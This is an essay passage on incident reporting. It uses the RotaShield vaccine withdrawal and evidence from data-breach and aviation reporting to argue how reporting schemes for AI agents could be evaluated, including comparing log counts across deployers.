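Reports of harm led to the withdrawal of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. By July 1999, a US reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants who had been given the vaccine, 12 of whom had fallen ill within a week of a dose. About 1.5 million doses had been given, and 14 to 16 such cases would have been expected by chance. But officials knew that doctors report only some cases, so they suspended use of the vaccine and began studies that compared vaccinated infants with others. The studies found roughly one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

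The reports showed officials where to look, but estimating the risk also took the number of doses and a comparison group. The equivalent for agents would be to follow up a few similar reports by searching the logs at every company using the same model or tool and counting the runs at each.

Evidence that reporting systems reduce harm overall is weaker. Identity-theft complaints fell after states required companies to report data breaches, but those laws also exposed companies to enforcement, which may explain part of the fall. Aviation reports have led to many documented repairs, yet the European Commission could not establish that its reporting rules had reduced accidents. Hospitals often failed to act on the reports they did receive.

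No study seems to have shown that incident reporting has made AI agents safer. The practice is too new, and hardly anyone publishes exposure data. A regulator could test this by introducing a reporting scheme for some groups of deployers before others and measuring harm in sampled logs from all of them.
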